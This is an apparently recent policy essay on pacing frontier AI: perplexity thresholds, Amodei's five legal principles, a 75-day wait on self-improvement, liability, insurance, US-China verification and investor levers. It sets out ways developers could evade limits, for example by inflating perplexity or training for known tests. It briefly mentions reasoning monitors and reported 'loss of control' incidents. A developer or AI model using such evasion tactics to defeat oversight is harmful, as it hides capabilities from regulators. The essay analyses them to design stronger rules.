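Suppose a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its log-perplexity is 0.77, and its perplexity is e raised to that power, or 2.15. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

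Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on some of the company's own computer code. The last column converts them into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Abilities | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
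| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | "Groundbreaking results" | 47% |
| Expected next step | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown | 50–51% |

The abilities changed far more than the probabilities. According to Pachocki, this is because pretraining gives a model abilities that nobody can predict, and later training brings them out. OpenAI has been able to use perplexity throughout, whereas ordinary tests become too easy within a few years. After seeing what the 0.76 model did in mathematics, he thinks AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up.

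OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody will cross until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The developers would then set another limit and milestone. He expects new abilities in the 0.68–0.70 range but doesn't say that the first limit should be there. Reuters noted that the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

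All the leading developers would have to join a common limit. Each would then lose less by stopping, because the others would have to stop at the same point. The leader would still lose its lead, since it would reach the limit first and wait there while the rest caught up. Microsoft has already supported the idea and reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models on OpenAI's test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Companies can therefore compare their models if they are willing to share the test data.

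A developer trying to get around the limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could use longer tokens. If the same text takes 20% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict and a log-perplexity of 0.70 becomes about 0.88, although the model is no less capable. Measuring log-perplexity per character would prevent this. The developer could also leave most code out of pretraining and add it later, so that the model does badly on a test made of code. An evaluator could make that harder by choosing several kinds of text in secret and running the test itself.

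A developer could get around a perplexity limit without cheating by stopping pretraining just short of it and using its computing power for reinforcement learning instead. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Perplexity could therefore be a useful part of a limit, but developers would also have to test the finished models.

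One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is still a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because so much recent progress comes from using it more efficiently. Agreeing on a capability threshold would still carry legal risk. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also raises doubts about whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would accept a limit. If one of these developers released a model that exceeded the limit, nobody could recall it, and the companies that had paused would have less reason to remain paused.

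### Amodei's five principles for a law

Congress could pass a law that binds the companies that would never sign a pledge. Amodei proposed five principles for such a law in his second essay. The middle column of the table is based on InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams.

| Principle | What the law would require | How a developer might get round it |
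|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report on the dangers of releasing a model, and of training it or using it internally | Write a report that meets the rules but reveals little |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block an unsafe model | Prepare the model for the known tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access like an employee's | Keep awkward discussions away from them |
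| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successors | Describe capabilities research as safety research |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set levels of ability until safeguards improve | Dispute that a model has reached the level |

A law would do more than any pledge to keep a developer that slows down from losing ground, because American rivals bound by the same law would have to obey it too. Its effect would still depend on the people enforcing it. thezvi likes risk reports and has learned a lot from them, but he doesn't know how to write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't satisfy with an unhelpful report.

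To block a training run, officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They could look at the size of the planned run and the abilities of the previous model, then test the new one at intervals during training and stop the run if the model crossed a threshold. Without clear rules and a quick appeal to a judge, an administration could use this power to punish a company it disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that a realistic worry.

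Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which would leave companies less room to argue that their safeguards were good enough. But before a developer finished a model, officials would still have to decide whether people could control it. A ban would therefore need most of the same tests and inspections.

### What a 75-day wait would do

The waiting period is the easiest of the five principles to put into numbers. Amodei would let an agency lengthen it substantially over time. The midpoint of his starting range is 75 days, more than five times as long as Anthropic's current experiment. This example uses that midpoint and assumes that a new generation of models normally arrives every six months, or about 183 days.

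If nobody could work on the next generation during the wait, the cycle would grow to 258 days, or 41% longer. But, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait, researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new one would let them work k times as fast, the delay is:

delay = 75 × (1 − 1/k) days

| Speed with the new model | Delay per generation | Increase in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 12.5 days | 7% |
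| Twice as fast | 37.5 days | 21% |
| 5 times as fast | 60 days | 33% |
| No progress possible without it | 75 days | 41% |

The wait slows research only a little while models are modest helpers, and much more once they do most of the work. This suits a safety rule because the danger of a runaway loop rises in the same way. The wait also means that if each new model had to help build the next one, a company could produce at most about five generations a year, however fast the models worked.

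The wait is less useful for giving safety researchers more time. If each new model doubled the speed of research, gaining the extra year that Amodei hopes for would take ten generations of models.

The same case allows a rough estimate of how soon China could catch up. American developers would lose about two months of progress a year. If Chinese developers kept to the Americans' former pace, a seven-month American lead would last more than three years, and probably longer, because Chinese labs would have less new American work to copy. People who expect China to catch up therefore have a much weaker argument against this rule than against a year-long stop.

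The rule has at least two loopholes. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid it by splitting one large advance into several small ones. Lawmakers could close this loophole by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed a full wait. Developers could also start pretraining the next model before the wait began, and Anthropic already develops its models in overlapping cycles.

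Nobody outside a developer could check whether it was following the rule. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express says that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators would need the logs that show which model worked on which project. Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that his competitors will do the same. A law would solve this problem, but it could take years.

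### The bills in Congress and the fear of incumbents

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of California and New York's approach into federal law. Developers would have to publish safety plans and report incidents and the risks of models they use internally. The bill would also create an emergency power to shut down a model, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*.

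The bill makes a single Commerce Department official responsible for enforcement and permanently overrides state laws on the same subjects. thezvi warns that if that official did nothing, nobody else could enforce the rules. He also notes that the bill doesn't require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level, so a company could report a danger accurately and continue.

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, which leaked this autumn. In *AI #191*, thezvi calls it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Amodei asks for more in his five principles than a bill centred on reporting, so it would be fair to judge Anthropic by whether its lobbyists now do the same.

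Critics such as David Sacks fear that the leading companies want rules that would burden everyone else. Sacks has complained about the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, but the legislative proposal Anthropic had already published in June also includes financial thresholds. It would require outside testing only if a model's training exceeded 10²⁵ calculations and its developer had either $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI research spending, according to BestHub. A start-up that adapted a free model would be far below both amounts. If Anthropic still supports those terms, this part of the capture argument is weak, though critics still have reason to watch who designs the tests.

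Open-weight developers worry that a regulator could later lower the thresholds until they covered free models. thezvi replies that no law can both guarantee that anyone may publish any model and protect the public from catastrophic ones. He is right that Congress has to choose, but Congress could still require a new vote before an agency lowers the thresholds.

Trump might be less likely to veto a bill limited to reporting and emergency powers than one that limits the speed of AI development, since his administration has already used export controls to block a model.

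### Liability without speed rules

Governments could make developers pay for the damage they cause and let each company choose its own pace. Enforcement would come mostly from injured people suing in court, and nobody would have to agree on a threshold.

In the first game between A and B, A earns 22 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does. Liability would make A slow down, even if B kept racing, if A expected to pay more than 22 in damages for racing. But the chance of disaster when A races alone is 10%, so the damages would have to exceed 220. That is more than twice the profits of the entire market, and A couldn't pay it. Liability therefore works badly for catastrophes, though it works well for accidents that a company can afford.

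Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. A court would then have to decide whether training a model at full speed was careless, and judges often look at what other companies in the industry do. If every company is racing, a court may see that as normal. Legal safety standards would give courts something else to compare a company with. This is a good reason to combine regulation with liability, as Amodei and thezvi both recommend.

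Governments don't have to wait for a catastrophe before suing an AI developer. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The case could make internal documents public, but probably too late to affect the next few models.

Compulsory insurance would help cover damages that a developer couldn't pay. An insurer also has reason to inspect a company and charge more if its safeguards are bad. Under a law first passed in 1957, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident at any plant. A similar fund for AI would give every developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

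Insurers have little experience with AI accidents, however, and premiums may be too small to affect the pace of development. Insuring a developer with a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage would cost at least $100 million a year. Halving the risk might save the company $50 million, which would pay for plenty of evaluators but not for a six-week delay. And if the government capped the industry's total liability, as it does for nuclear power, the public would bear any losses above the cap.

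### A verified agreement with China

American laws and lawsuits can't do much about Chinese developers. Amodei's September essay describes four levels of international cooperation. The lowest is a ban on clearly dangerous uses, such as AI-assisted bioweapons. The next two are joint testing and a limit on the speed of self-improvement. The highest is a broad slowdown or pause, which he considers unlikely soon.

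Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to go much further. They propose that the American and Chinese governments lead a group of countries that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. An agreement like this would remove the main reason for governments to press for speed, and much of what any one company would lose by slowing down.

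Compliance would be difficult to check. The New Indian Express notes that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, so a limit on the size of training runs is easier to verify than a limit on self-improvement. But better methods would gradually weaken a limit on size. If each year they halved the computing needed for a given result, after three years a run at the limit would achieve as much as one eight times as large does today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, although a small research team is far easier to hide than a data centre.

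The United States could tolerate some cheating while it is ahead. With a seven-month lead and inspections that would expose a secret project within three months, it could resume training before China overtook it. The Chinese government may find that arrangement less attractive because it would help the United States stay ahead.

The New Indian Express also describes a model of the race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and taking away that country's chips doesn't stop the sprint. The newspaper criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls could still give governments more time if they work, but they also make China more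 suspicious. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The new incident hotline would be a natural place to start changing that view, because each government could show the other what its own models had done.

### Speeding up while paying for safety

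Governments could also choose to keep accelerating and spend much more on safety and security. Patients would get new treatments sooner, and the United States would keep its lead. Better security is useful at any pace of development, and researchers can learn more from advanced models than from old ones. Slowing down would be unnecessary if safety research advanced fast enough.

Government funding so far falls short of that ambition. ChinaTalk mentions $10 million for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will together invest that much roughly every seven minutes this year, and METR, a nonprofit, raised about seven times that amount in six months. A government that wanted to accelerate responsibly could increase funding for AI testing without asking any company to wait, and outsiders could easily check whether it had.

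It would be harder to tell whether the spending worked. Some safety experiments take months however much money researchers have, and Pachocki, who wants AI to advance, expects alignment research to fall behind if pretraining suddenly speeds up. This option helps a developer that wants to wait only to the extent that faster safety research shortens the wait. The option would be much safer with a rule, set in advance, that training must stop if a model passes a stated level of ability before researchers can monitor it. That rule would bring back part of Amodei's fifth principle, but companies could go as fast as they liked until they had to stop.

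### What investors and customers can ask for

Investors and customers can act without waiting for Congress, and they control much of what a developer loses by slowing down. Lenders could reduce the financial risk of a delay. In the earlier loan example, a delay cut a company's earnings to 1.8 times its interest payments, below the lender's minimum of 2. A clause could lower that minimum to 1.5 for six months if an outside evaluator confirmed that the company had delayed a model for safety. The company would then avoid a default, and the evaluator's check would make it harder for the company to blame safety for poor sales.

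New shareholders could demand similar protection before they invest. OpenAI is looking for $20 billion, and an investor could withhold part of its share until the company gives evaluators the access Altman promised. Cloud companies could let a developer postpone deliveries of computing power during a confirmed delay, perhaps for a fee. There is little public sign that investors or suppliers have asked for such terms, and many have a reason not to because they profit when a developer expands.

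Large customers could put safety conditions in their contracts. A bank, which can't inspect a training run, can ask for a recent independent evaluation, prompt notice of serious incidents and the right to end the contract if the developer breaks its published safety rules. It could also agree to keep spending a minimum amount if the developer delays its next model for safety reasons. A delay that cost a developer 8% of its revenue would pay for itself if such contracts raised its remaining revenue by about 9%.

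Governments are especially important customers because they can set the same terms for many agencies at once. The Trump administration has already used purchasing to punish Anthropic for limiting how the military could use Claude, and another administration could use it to reward developers that accept independent audits. Private customers may be less willing to wait for a slower developer, as Google's gains in November suggest, and a purchasing condition won't change much if only a few of them adopt it.

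People who depend on a developer would benefit from knowing how it would decide whether to delay its work. Anthropic told investors about the pretraining run it had already postponed and warned that it might postpone others. A fuller disclosure would name the people who can stop a training run, describe the evidence they look at and explain what has to happen before work resumes. Investors could then tell whether a delay was a planned precaution or the result of a sudden crisis.

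A developer could also give its training schedule to an independent auditor in advance. If it later announced a six-week delay, the auditor could confirm when the run was originally due to start, without showing the schedule to competitors. The developer might submit a start date it never expected to meet and then take credit for the delay. The auditor could catch this by checking whether the chips, data and staff would have been ready on that day.
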